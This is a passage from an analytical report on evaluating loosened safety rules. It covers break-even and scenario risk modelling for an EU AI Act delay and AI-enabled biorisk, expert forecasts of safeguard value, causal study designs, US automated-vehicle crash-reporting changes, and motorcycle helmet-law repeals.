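The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has looked at similar shortcuts. Her *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) closed three cases about proposals on companies' due diligence, migrant smuggling and farm policy. The Commission had skipped impact assessments for all three, citing urgency. She found that the shortcomings, taken together, amounted to maladministration, and wrote that the Commission had interpreted "urgent" so broadly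 that any situation could qualify if its political leadership decided so. In the due diligence case, the Commission gave its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment. In the farm case, according to the Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025), the complainants said that the document setting out the evidence appeared seven months after the law had passed. The Commission answered that its rules are not legally binding and allow exceptions in urgent cases.

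None of the three proposals concerned AI, and the finding doesn't automatically apply to the AI change. There, the Commission argued that the amendments were technical, and it published its staff document along with the proposal. But the Ombudsman also objected that the Commission's rules did not describe what a document replacing an impact assessment should contain, and that criticism does apply. The Commission has since promised to assess a proposal's key impacts in such documents. The complainants also wanted them to list the missing information. If the staff document on AI had stated that nobody had estimated the effect on safety, legislators would have learned more than they did from "not expected".

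### Break-even analysis

When nobody has estimated the harm, an assessor can ask how much harm it would take to cancel the savings:

break-even harm = savings ÷ value of avoiding one unit of harm

Governments often put a money value on preventing a death to compare safety measures. At the Commission's estimate of €68–204 million a year, a 16-month delay saves about €91–272 million. With an illustrative value of €4 million per death, that equals the value of preventing 23 to 68 deaths. The savings outweigh the harm if the delay causes fewer than 23 extra deaths in total and no other harm, but not if it causes more than 68. Between those figures, the answer depends on where the true savings fall in the estimated range.

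These numbers let the assessor ask whether the delay could plausibly kill dozens of people. They are not predictions, because nobody can say how many people it will kill. The EU has about 450 million people, so even 68 deaths over 16 months would not show up in mortality statistics, and the assessor has to consider what the systems do. Apart from some safety components in transport, the systems that got the 16-month delay are mostly software such as CV filters and credit scoring, which rarely causes deaths. The delay probably passes if deaths are the only test.

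But most of these duties were never mainly meant to prevent deaths, so a break-even analysis that counts only deaths may make an expensive delay look cheap. The duties on CV filters, for instance, are there largely to prevent discrimination. An assessor who is willing to put a price on that harm can include it. Suppose that each wrongful rejection costs the applicant €5,000. The delay's savings then equal the cost of 18,000 to 54,000 wrongful rejections. In the earlier invented example, checking the filters prevented 8,000 wrongful rejections a year for every million annual applications, at realistic compliance, or about 10,700 over 16 months. So the delay would break even if employers ran between 1.7 million and 5.1 million applications a year through such filters, which does not seem a large number for the whole EU.

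Many people will object to the €5,000 price because they regard discrimination as a wrong that savings elsewhere can't make up for, and EU law treats freedom from discrimination as a right. An assessor can respect this by leaving out the price and reporting the euros saved by companies that sell and use AI alongside the number of people wrongly turned down. This also shows that the savings go to different people from those who are harmed, which a single total would hide.

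The savings are about as uncertain as the harm. The table shows how the break-even point, at €4 million per death, changes under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Saving over 16 months | Break-even deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission's figures | €91–272 million | 23–68 |
| Average only the companies that gave an estimate | €151–453 million | 38–113 |
| Only 40 percent of companies would have complied | €36–109 million | 9–27 |
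| Standards would have arrived halfway through | €45–136 million | 11–34 |
| Count ordinary compliance costs as well | €357–1,072 million | 89–268 |

The last row is included because the Commission counted only the extra cost of complying without standards, but a delay also lets companies put off the ordinary cost, at least for a while. All rows slightly overstate the savings because they apply the 16-month delay to every high-risk system, although AI inside products gets only 12 months.

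The third row matters most for the argument about the delay. The Commission calculated the saving as if every company would have complied and paid to do so, yet the strongest argument for the delay was that compliance would have been poor. An assessor should use the same compliance rate to estimate the money saved and the protection lost. If only 40 percent of companies would have complied, the delay gives up less protection but also saves less money, so the trade-off is no better. It improves only if the companies that would have ignored the rule are the ones with the worst systems.

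Break-even analysis is also useful for rare, severe harms. Suppose that dropping a rule for frontier developers saves €100 million a year, but could make an epidemic that kills 100,000 people more likely. At €4 million per death, the epidemic would cost €400 billion. Dropping the rule would therefore break even if it raised the yearly chance of the epidemic by 0.025 percentage points, or 1 in 4,000. Judging whether the increase would be that large still requires estimating a very small probability.

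### Risk models built from scenarios

One way to do this is to break the path to harm into steps and estimate each one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adapts this approach from other safety-critical fields. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), researchers applied it to cyberattacks in six stages:

1. Choose the scenarios, such as a certain type of criminal attacking a certain type of target.
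2. Split each scenario into the steps that lead to the damage.
3. Estimate the risk with little or no AI, using threat intelligence, past cases and expert review.
4. Pick measurable indicators of what AI can do, such as scores on tests of hacking skill.
5. Estimate how far a given score would raise each part of the risk.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation, drawing thousands of random values from the range around each one to get a spread of possible results.

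*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, lists four places where AI can add to the risk: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the fifth-stage estimates for one scenario. For the other scenarios, the researchers experimented with language models as substitutes, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

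To estimate the effect of loosening a rule, an assessor would run such a model with the rule and without it. If the rule affects only one step, the ratio between the results doesn't depend on the other steps. For example, if dropping a check on customers doubles an attacker's chance of getting through one step, it doubles the risk of the whole scenario. The ratio is therefore more reliable than the total risk, which depends on every estimate in the chain, but the expected-harm formula requires the total.

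A model of bioterrorism shows how uncertain the totals can be. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) used six parameters to estimate the chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic in a given year. The estimate was 0.15 percent without advanced AI help and 1.0 percent if AI systems became good enough to coach an attacker and nobody added safeguards. Expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Eleven reviewers (six subject experts and five people with strong forecasting records) gave somewhat lower medians, rising from 0.1 percent to 0.6 percent.

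The range around Righetti's second figure runs from 0.15 percent, which is the central estimate without AI, to 13 percent. The 14,000 is the median of the simulated results, but expected harm is the mean, which the worst cases pull upwards. An assessor who puts the median into the formula will therefore understate the harm. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, a common assumption for quantities that could vary a hundredfold, the mean would be roughly four times as high.

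Scenario models include only the routes to harm that someone thought of, and Righetti covers just one, so a total should usually count as a minimum. They can also mishandle steps that depend on each other. If five steps each have a 50 percent chance of success and are independent, the chance of getting through all five is about 3 percent. But if the same skill decides all five, an attacker who gets through the first will probably get through the rest, and the overall chance approaches 50 percent.

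The link between test scores and real attacks is perhaps the weakest part of the estimate. Turner, who has spent 15 years in and around biodefence, examines the gap between what the tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026). *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research available at the time and found it young, often speculative and limited in its methods. Researchers have since run larger trials, and AI models have improved a great deal, so its conclusions about the models are out of date. But researchers still need both things it called for, a sound theory of how AI adds to the threat and a good way to test that theory.

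### Expert forecasts and the value of safeguards

The other approach is to ask people for the probability directly. In a structured forecast, each member of a panel privately gives a precise answer, such as the chance that a defined event happens in 2028. In the Delphi method, they then see the others' answers and can revise their own. To estimate the effect of loosening a rule, assessors can ask the same panel for two probabilities, one with the rule and one without it.

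The closest example for AI safeguards is a 2025 study described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions, to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists in a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

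The panel's median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent if AI allowed half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4 percent if a package of safeguards was also in place. The package required developers to keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round their restrictions. It also required companies that make custom DNA to screen their customers and orders.

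The safeguards therefore reduce the annual risk of the epidemic by 0.85 percentage points, almost nine-tenths of the risk AI adds in that scenario. Since the epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, they prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year, or at least €3.4 billion in losses at €4 million per death. Removing the whole package would have to save at least that much each year to break even.

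This figure covers the package as a whole, so a legislature cannot use it to estimate the effect of dropping only one part, such as the duty to screen DNA orders. It also depends on AI having reached a certain level, and experts can misjudge when that will happen. Most of the experts thought that models would match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. An official who relies on forecasts that are five years too late may decide too late that a safeguard matters.

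In early 2026 the researchers checked a related forecast. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks for eight weeks, some with only the internet and others also with AI models from summer 2025. Beforehand, 77 forecasters had predicted that 12 percent of the internet-only group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the three main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 percent and 5.2 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30 and 40 percent, and superforecasters came closest, predicting 8 and 16 percent.

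After seeing these results, 30 of the 65 forecasters who answered again left their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak unchanged, and the median fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Novices' laboratory skill is only one part of the risk, and the forecasters treated it that way. They likewise said they would only roughly double their estimate if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. Today's models are far more capable than those in the trial, so officials can learn little from its result about how much AI helps now.

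The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (September 2026) introduced a dashboard of forecasts by four leading AI models. The models' median forecast was a 0.47 percent chance by 2030, and a 6 percent chance by 2050, that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity. A human expert panel had given 0.3 percent and 2 percent. Models can answer hundreds of questions, so asking about every safeguard separately would take little effort, and the institute has published preliminary forecasts for different policies. An AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark in July 2026, but doing well on questions that are soon resolved is weaker evidence of skill at forecasting events that may never happen. A government using these forecasts to judge a frontier AI rule would also be relying on models built by the companies the rule binds.

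Human panels can disagree widely, partly because of how researchers word the question. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, the panel gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85 percent. The answers are less alarming than they look, because the study counts financial losses above $100 billion as catastrophes, as well as more than a million deaths, and its categories probably overlap. Even so, the experts probably didn't believe this total. People who judge risks one at a time may not notice what their answers imply together. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may also overrate dangers that have recently been in the news or that their field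 often discusses.

Medians also hide disagreement within a panel. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the first-round estimates of outbreak risk ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold spread. For the rule whose removal saves €100 million a year, the break-even point is an added risk of 0.025 percentage points. For a forecaster who puts the present risk at 1 percent, removal reaches that point if it raises the risk by one-fortieth. At the median of 0.3 percent, it would have to raise the risk by one-twelfth. At 0.005 percent, it would have to make an epidemic six times as likely.

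## Measuring the effect after the change

After a government loosens a rule, analysts can count crashes, deaths or complaints instead of forecasting them, but they still have to estimate how many would have occurred under the old rule.

In an invented example, one region stops requiring yearly brake inspections for lorries. Lorry crashes killed 100 people there in the year before the change and 130 in the year after. In the rest of the country, where inspections continued, deaths rose from 200 to 220. How many deaths did the change cause?

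### Five designs, from weakest to strongest

A before-and-after comparison uses only the region's own two figures and gives an estimate of 30 extra deaths. The analyst has to assume that deaths would have stayed at 100 if inspections had continued, which is rarely safe because traffic, weather and hospital care also affect deaths. Figures for earlier years can reveal a mistake that these two can't. If the region usually had about 115 deaths and the ministry dropped inspections after an unusually good year, deaths would probably have risen anyway. Politicians may well find it easier to loosen a rule after a good year, in which case a before-and-after comparison will tend to exaggerate the harm.

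An interrupted time series uses many observations, such as monthly deaths for five years before and after the change. The analyst fits a trend to the earlier months, extends it past the date of the change, and measures how far actual deaths depart from it. If deaths went from 100 to 130 in the year after the change but had already been rising by 6 a year, the projection would be 106 and the effect 24. This works if the old trend would have continued and nothing else that matters happened at about the same time. To check this, the analyst can repeat the analysis as if the rule had changed on other dates. If breaks of a similar size appear at those dates, the break at the real date is weak evidence of an effect. The analyst can also look at an outcome that inspections can't affect, such as deaths in crashes without lorries. If those deaths jump too, something other than the rule change is the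 cause. The design is poor at finding slow effects, such as deaths from brakes that wear out over years, because they produce no sudden break in the trend.

Difference-in-differences brings in the places that kept the rule. The analyst assumes that deaths in the region would have grown at the same rate as elsewhere, which was 10 percent:

expected deaths without the change = 100 × 220 ÷ 200 = 110

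effect = 130 − 110 = 20 deaths, an increase of 20 ÷ 110 = 18 percent

The other 10 of the 30 extra deaths would have happened anyway. The region can be more dangerous than the rest of the country without making the estimate wrong, but deaths in both must have been going to follow the same trend if the rule hadn't changed. Statisticians call this the parallel trends assumption. An analyst can compare the two trends in the years before the change, and if the region's deaths were already growing faster, the estimate is wrong. Matching past trends make the assumption more plausible but don't prove it.

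The result also depends on whether "the same trend" means that deaths would have risen by the same percentage as elsewhere or by the same number. If they would have risen by the same number, the region would have had 120 deaths and the effect would be 10. Percentages usually make more sense when places differ in size, but the analyst should choose between them before seeing the figures.

Even when the assumption holds, chance can produce differences like these. If deaths vary randomly around a steady underlying rate, the standard error of the log ratio is √(1/100 + 1/130 + 1/200 + 1/220), or about 0.165. The 95 percent range around the 18 percent increase runs from a fall of 14 percent to a rise of 63 percent, so one year of data from one region can't rule out that the change had no effect.

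Synthetic control is useful when only one place has changed its rule and no other place resembles it. The analyst builds a comparison from several places, weighting them so that their average follows the region's past as closely as possible. Suppose the region has 10 million people and had 10 lorry deaths per million before the change and 13 after. Two other regions had 8 and 12 before the change, and an equal mix of them had stayed close to the region's rate for ten years. If their rates then rise to 8.4 and 13, the mix rises to 10.7, so the estimated effect is 2.3 per million, or 23 deaths. The analyst assumes that places that moved together before would have continued to do so without the change.

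If no mix of other regions closely matches the past of the region that dropped the rule, the method has failed and the analyst should say so. Otherwise, the usual test is to repeat the calculation for every region that kept the rule, as if each had dropped it. If several of them show gaps as large as the real one, the real gap is probably noise. With 19 such regions, the region that dropped the rule would have the largest gap by luck one time in 20, so a small country with few regions can't get strong evidence this way. Researchers have used comparisons between places to study US states that repealed motorcycle helmet laws or raised speed limits.

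In a randomised exemption, which governments seldom use, the government draws lots to decide which firms may stop the inspections. If it exempts 200 of 400 haulage firms at random, the two groups differ at the start only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large chance differences are likely to be. The analyst no longer has to assume anything about trends, but does have to assume that exempting one firm doesn't affect another and that firms behave in the trial as they would under a general exemption. Signs of failure include groups with different accident records at the start, firms that drop out, and exempt firms that keep inspecting because their insurers insist. In that last case the trial measures the effect of permission to stop rather than the effect of stopping, though that may be what the ministry wants to know.

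### What spoils the comparison

Spillovers between places are a common problem. Lorries with bad brakes also drive outside the region where their owners are based. Suppose that 5 of the 20 extra deaths happen across the border. The region then records 125 deaths and the rest of the country 225, and difference-in-differences gives an effect of 12.5 instead of 20. Those 5 deaths are missing from the region's count, and they also raise the number of deaths the analyst would expect there without the change. The problem is worse for software, because if a company sells one version of its product nationwide, loosening a rule in one state may change the product in every state or in none.

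Firms may also act before the official date, as they could once the Commission had proposed the EU delay. If owners skip inspections as soon as the minister announces the change, some of the extra deaths fall in the "before" year and shrink the measured effect. The "before" year should therefore end before the announcement.

When several changes happen at once, the designs measure their combined effect. If the region also raised the speed limit for lorries that month, no amount of data on total deaths will separate the effects of the two changes, unless another region made only one of them. Analysts will have the same difficulty with the EU's changes to its AI Act.

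A related problem arises when places loosen a rule in different years. Suppose deaths in region A rise from 100 to 110 in the first year after it drops inspections and to 120 in the second. Region B drops them a year after A, and its deaths also rise from 100 to 110. An analyst who compares B with A sees deaths rise 10 percent in B and 9 percent in A in the same year, and concludes that dropping inspections had almost no effect. Only places that have not yet loosened the rule are a fair comparison.

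Analysts can fool themselves by choosing the outcome after seeing the data. Someone who tests 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Campaigners or industry bodies can then publish only the outcome that supports their position. Analysts can guard against this by publishing the outcome they will measure, the comparison group and the dates before the rule changes.

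### When the harm is rare

These designs depend on counting events. If a harmful event happens on average *r* times a year, the chance of none in *n* years is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. So *n* years without an event rule out only rates above about 3/*n* a year, with 95 percent confidence. Ten years without an event are still compatible with an average of about one every three years.

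Detecting a change takes even longer. Suppose that a certain type of accident happened once a year on average under the old rule, that this rate is known exactly, and that loosening the rule doubles it. An analyst who wants at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting the doubling (the study's "power") needs about nine years of data. At the old rate, there would be nine accidents on average in that time, and 15 or more only about 4 percent of the time, so 15 is a reasonable threshold for raising the alarm. If the rate has doubled, the average is 18, and the count reaches 15 about 79 percent of the time.

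In practice nobody knows the old rate exactly. If the analyst has to estimate it from earlier data, they need about 18 years of data from before the change and 18 from after. Hardly any industry stays the same for 36 years, so other changes will have affected the rate too.

Detecting a change in risk depends on having enough events. Detecting a doubling takes about nine expected events at the old rate. That means 900 years for an accident with a 1 percent chance each year, but about a month for lorry deaths at 100 a year. Smaller changes need far more events. Detecting a 10 percent rise takes about 650, or six and a half years at 100 deaths a year, even if the old rate is known.

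### Precursors

One way to get more events is to count precursors, the frequent lesser events that sometimes lead to disaster, such as near misses between aircraft. If a precursor happens 100 times a year and loosening the rule doubles its rate too, the analyst can detect this in about a month, or with about two months of data on each side if they have to estimate the old rate. This only works if the precursor and the harm move together:

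serious accidents per year = precursors per year × share of precursors that become serious

A precursor misleads when the rule affects the share of precursors that become serious accidents. Dropping a requirement for sprinklers doesn't cause more small fires, so the count of small fires stays the same while more of them kill people. A precursor also misleads when the minor and major events have different causes. A fall in scrapes at car park speed is weak evidence about collisions on motorways. People may also report more or fewer precursors for reasons unrelated to safety, and firms that know a regulator is watching a number have a reason to classify events so that they aren't counted. Before relying on a precursor, the analyst should check whether it rose and fell with serious accidents in the past, and whether the loosened rule prevented precursors or stopped them from becoming serious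 accidents.

Self-driving car crashes show how a plausible sign of severity can mislead. Regulators often treat a tow-away as evidence of a serious crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, analysed 2,450 US crashes of automated vehicles from 2021 to 2026 and found 791 in which only the automated vehicle was towed, against 159 in which only the other party's was. Damage can't explain the difference, because the automated vehicle was usually standing still when the other one hit it. Operators send a tow truck for any vehicle that can't resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight. When Jang counted every tow as a sign of severity, reversing crashes made up about ten times as large a share of severe crashes as they do for human drivers, but no severe reversing crashes remained when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle.

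### The cut in US crash reports

Measuring the effect is possible only if someone still collects the data. When the loosened rule is a duty to report, the government removes the data people would need to judge the change, as the United States did in 2025.

Since 2021 an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes that happen while their driving software is on or within 30 seconds of its use. The order covers automated driving systems, such as those in Waymo's robotaxis, which do all the driving within set conditions. It also covers "Level 2" systems, such as Tesla's driver assistance, which steer and brake but need an attentive human driver. In late 2024, press reports said that a team advising the incoming president had recommended abolishing the order. NHTSA kept it but narrowed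 it in the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025.

| Event | Before | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 car towed away, but no death, hospital trip, airbag deployment or blow to a pedestrian or cyclist | Report | No report |
| Another vehicle hits an automated vehicle and does damage of $1,000 or less, with nothing more serious | Report | No report |
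| Crash involving a pedestrian or cyclist whom no vehicle struck | Report | No report on that ground alone |
| Most serious crashes | First report within one day | Report within five days |
| Month without any crashes | Report saying so | No report |

The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *NHTSA Announces First Actions Under Trump Administration's New Framework*, highlights the narrower test for pedestrians and cyclists. Companies also no longer have to file duplicate reports of the same crash or update reports when they have nothing new to add. These last two changes probably do little harm. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents state licensing agencies and opposed some of the other changes, accepted them as having "minimal safety cost" in its *Comments* (2026).

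In the order, the agency promised to "maintain the safety benefits of reporting while reducing unnecessary burdens". NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice replying to public comments, explains the reasons at more length. After reading thousands of reports, the agency's staff thought that minor bumps were less likely to lead to useful investigations, and wanted to spend their time on worse crashes. They estimated that companies would spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319. They also noted that the agency still reads police reports, press coverage and drivers' complaints.

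Consumer Reports complained in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) that NHTSA had dropped Level 2 tow-aways from the reporting requirement and done nothing about companies that under-report. In a later comment, Consumer Reports (2026) cited a fatal crash in San Antonio involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of the crash from a social media post two weeks afterwards, although it was collecting data from its cars for other purposes. A company must report a crash only once it has notice of it, so one that doesn't look for crashes has less to report. NHTSA answered that notice from any source counts, and kept its definition of notice.

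AAMVA objected that patterns of minor failures can be "leading indicators of systemic defects", and that a car that fails to avoid another driver's mistake may have a fault in its software. AAMVA overstated how many crashes the new threshold excludes, since companies must still report a low-cost crash if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. But they no longer have to report a low-cost crash in which another driver hits the automated vehicle, as AAMVA feared.

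NHTSA has a fair case that such crashes are poor early signs of defects. Jang found that in rear-end crashes above a certain severity, automated vehicles were struck about eight times as often as they struck someone else, so most of the discarded reports probably described other people's errors. A car that brakes abruptly for no good reason also gets hit from behind, but Jang found no sign of such braking in how the vehicles were moving when struck. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger found that driverless Waymo cars were rear-ended 40 percent less often than human drivers, which is also evidence against the braking explanation, though only for Waymo.

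### What analysts can still measure

Even the number of reports the cut removed is hard to determine. The Associated Press (2025), in *Tesla Could Benefit the Most From New NHTSA Rules*, counted 1,040 Level 2 crashes in the twelve months before the announcement, more than 800 of them involving Teslas. NHTSA told the AP that 8 percent of reported crashes had to be reported only because a vehicle was towed, which would be about 83 of the 1,040. Outsiders can't check this because the tow-away column in the public database was mostly blank.

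Reports then increased. NHTSA expects about 3,704 Level 2 reports a year under the narrower rule and says this fits what it has received so far. The two counts may not cover exactly the same crashes, but a naive before-and-after comparison would suggest that crashes more than tripled. However, more people now drive with these systems, and companies may have become better at reporting. Crash counts alone can't separate these causes from a real decline in safety.

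*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that, without mileage, crash counts mix how well a system drives with how much people use it. In a public comment, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026), a research body funded by insurers, asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location. NHTSA declined because of the extra burden, saying that its crash-reporting order is an early-warning system and is not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. Mileage figures would also have addressed Elon Musk's complaint that the old rules made Tesla look bad because its cars log more miles than its rivals'.

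*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compared automated-vehicle incidents in 2024 and 2025. It had to extrapolate the miles driven from an industry association's estimates, which stopped in May 2025, and from milestones that Waymo had publicised. Any comparison of those two years also includes data from before and after the change in what companies had to report. NHTSA has since changed the data field it uses for its charts of automated-vehicle crashes.

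Another difficulty is that the reporting cut came with a second change. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reported that the Department of Transportation announced the cut in April 2025 together with an expansion of its exemption programme for automated vehicles, which now also covers vehicles built in the United States. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet has 200 crashes a year, of which 120 are minor bumps caused by other drivers, and that looser exemptions raise crashes of every type by a quarter. The true total rises to 250, but the company reports only the 100 that still qualify, so the official count halves even though crashes have increased.

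Waymo also stopped publishing a comparison between its rate of property-damage crashes and that of human drivers. Companies must now report a low-damage crash if the automated vehicle hit something, but not if another vehicle hit it. In the September 2025 notes to its safety data, Waymo (2025) explained that no data on human drivers follow this rule, which made the comparison "impossible". The loss was limited because Waymo already regarded that benchmark as its least trustworthy and expected its comparisons of injuries and airbag deployments to be unaffected. Most other operators publish little or no mileage, so nobody could calculate comparable rates for them before the change either.

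Teoh and colleagues, who work at the IIHS, read the reports on 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 in the old data and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 percent of them to the police. They think the new thresholds are closer to those for police reports, though the IIHS said in its comment that it is unclear whether the two match. A change that makes data more comparable with police records can therefore still make them less comparable with the same agency's earlier data. Analysts could restore the comparison by applying the new threshold to the old reports, but this may be difficult because the IIHS found that "minor damage" in a company's account could mean a scratched bumper or what seemed to be a broken rear windshield.

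Press coverage can't replace mandatory incident reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared 75 automated-vehicle incidents covered by the media with the collision reports that California requires by law. The two series hardly moved together, and only two of the five turning points in the official reports appeared in the media series.

The best remaining option is to use outcomes that companies had to report both before and after June 2025, such as airbag deployments, deaths and collisions with pedestrians. These serious crashes are rare, so an analyst without data on minor crashes must wait longer to detect a change. Jang's other approach compares the mix of crash types instead of their rate, so it needs no mileage data, but the national sample of crashes by human drivers that Jang used ends in 2024, before the amendment. Neither Jang nor Teoh and colleagues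 measured the amendment's effect on safety.

A regulator can avoid much of this by running the old and new rules side by side for a year, or by keeping the old reporting duty for a random tenth of crashes. The IIHS suggested a simpler form for minor crashes, which would have cut the paperwork while still counting them. NHTSA did keep the 30-second window, partly because changing it might make it difficult to compare trends with earlier versions of the order. It now plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which will give it another chance to apply the same reasoning to minor crashes.

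## Loosened rules on frequent accidents: motorcycle helmets and speed limits

NHTSA keeps a census of fatal crashes in the United States, so researchers who study road deaths there don't depend on what companies choose to report. Because states have loosened their road rules at different times, researchers can often compare places that changed a rule with places that kept it.

Helmet laws have the longest record. From 1967 the federal government threatened to withhold highway money from any state that did not make all motorcyclists wear helmets, and 47 states had such a law by 1975. Congress then dropped the penalty, and by 1978 half the states had repealed or narrowed their laws. In 1991 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed 20 studies of death rates before, during and after these laws. Most found rates 20 to 40 percent lower while a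 law covered every rider. If repeal reverses that effect, the death rate should rise by between 25 percent (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25) and 67 percent (1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67) after later repeals.

### Arkansas and Texas, 1997

In 1997 Arkansas and Texas stopped requiring helmets for most riders aged 21 and over. *Evaluation of Motorcycle Helmet Law Repeal In Arkansas and Texas* (Preusser, Hedlund and Ulmer, 2000) compared 1996, the last full year under the old laws, with 1998, the first full year under the new ones. Helmet use observed at the roadside fell from 97 percent in both states to 52 percent in Arkansas and 66 percent in Texas by May 1998. Deaths of motorcycle drivers rose from 19 to 23 in Arkansas and from 101 to 132 in Texas.

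The Arkansas death counts are too small to be conclusive. By the method used earlier for lorry deaths, the 95 percent range around the 21 percent increase runs from a fall of about a third to more than a doubling. Registered motorcycles also rose by 28 percent, so deaths per motorcycle fell slightly. In Texas, registrations hardly changed and police recorded only about 2 percent more injured riders, so growth in riding can't explain a 31 percent rise in deaths. Chance is a more plausible explanation, since the 95 percent range for that increase runs from 1 to 69 percent.

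Preusser and colleagues had no comparison state for deaths, but for head injuries they used Oklahoma, which required helmets only for riders under 18 throughout. Between the last five months of 1996 and the same months of 1997, the share of injured riders with head injuries rose from 21 to 27 percent in Arkansas and fell from 32 to 28 percent in Oklahoma. Oklahoma is an imperfect comparison, though, because helmet use among its injured riders rose from 40 to 52 percent without any change in the law.

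### Florida, 2000

In July 2000 Florida exempted riders aged 21 and over from its helmet law if they carried at least $10,000 of medical insurance. In *Evaluation of the Repeal of the All-Rider Motorcycle Helmet Law in Florida*, Ulmer and Northrup (2005) had many more deaths to analyze, and they compared Florida with Georgia, which kept its law.

Before the repeal, almost every Florida rider wore headgear, but an estimated 35 percent wore headgear that did not meet the federal safety standard. By 2002, 47 percent wore a proper helmet, 6 percent wore a substandard one and 47 percent wore none. The use of proper helmets therefore fell by about 18 percentage points, from about 65 percent to 47. Assuming that every rider had complied with the law before the repeal would have put the drop at 53 points.

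Motorcycle deaths averaged 181 a year in the 30 months before the change and 280 in the 30 months after it. Registrations grew by about a third between the two periods. The study's figures support at least five estimates of the increase in deaths:

| Method | Increase in deaths |
|---|---|
| 2001–02 against 1998–99, with no comparison | 71% |
| The same years, relative to the rise in deaths nationally | 25% |
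| 30 months either side, allowing for growth in registrations | 16% |
| Deaths per registered motorcycle, relative to the national change | 7% |
| Monthly time series, with Georgia as the comparison | 9.1 deaths a month, or about 60% |

Ulmer and Northrup give an increase of 24 percent for the third method. They expected 242 deaths a year from the growth in registrations alone, but compared this with the 301 deaths in 2002, the last year of the period. Comparing it with the annual average for the same 30 months, 280, gives an increase of 16 percent.

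In the time series model, the repeal accounts for slightly more than the whole rise in deaths. The model included motorcycle registrations, but their estimated effect was not significant, probably in part because they climbed at about the same time as the law changed and the model could not separate the two. Deaths had also begun to rise in the first half of 2000, before the repeal took effect. Some riders may have stopped wearing helmets early, but something else may also have been pushing deaths up.

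Whether to adjust for growth in riding depends on why riding grew. If more people took up motorcycling for unrelated reasons, an analyst should remove their deaths from the estimate. If some of them took it up because they no longer had to wear a helmet, their deaths are a consequence of the repeal, and measuring deaths per registered motorcycle hides them. Ulmer and Northrup expect registrations to rise in any state that drops its law, so the second case is plausible. Registrations are also a poor measure of riding, since the average American motorcycle covered 2,645 miles in 1998 and 1,909 in 2002.

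Injury patterns help separate the effect of missing helmets from the effect of more riding. Hospital admissions of motorcyclists rose by 40 percent, but admissions for head injuries rose by more than 80 percent. More riding should raise both by about the same proportion, so the larger rise in head injuries is good evidence that riding without helmets did harm.

Riders under 21 still had to wear helmets, but 101 of them died in 2001–03, up from 35 in 1997–99, and the share of those killed who weren't wearing a helmet rose from 26 to 45 percent. Ulmer and Northrup blame the difficulty of enforcing a law that covers only some riders, since an officer can't easily tell a passing rider's age or insurance status. An assessor who counted only the newly exempt riders would have missed these deaths.

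### Michigan, 2012

In April 2012, Michigan made helmets optional for licensed riders aged 21 and over who carried an extra $20,000 of insurance. *The Impact of Michigan’s Partial Repeal of the Universal Motorcycle Helmet Law* (Carter, Buckley and colleagues, 2017) compared the twelve months before and after the change, without a comparison state. Helmet use among riders in crashes fell from 93 to 71 percent. The share of crash victims who died barely changed, from 3.3 to 3.2 percent. But among riders treated in trauma centres, the share with a head injury rose from 43 to 50 percent, and the share who needed brain surgery or similar treatment rose from 3.7 to 6.5 percent.

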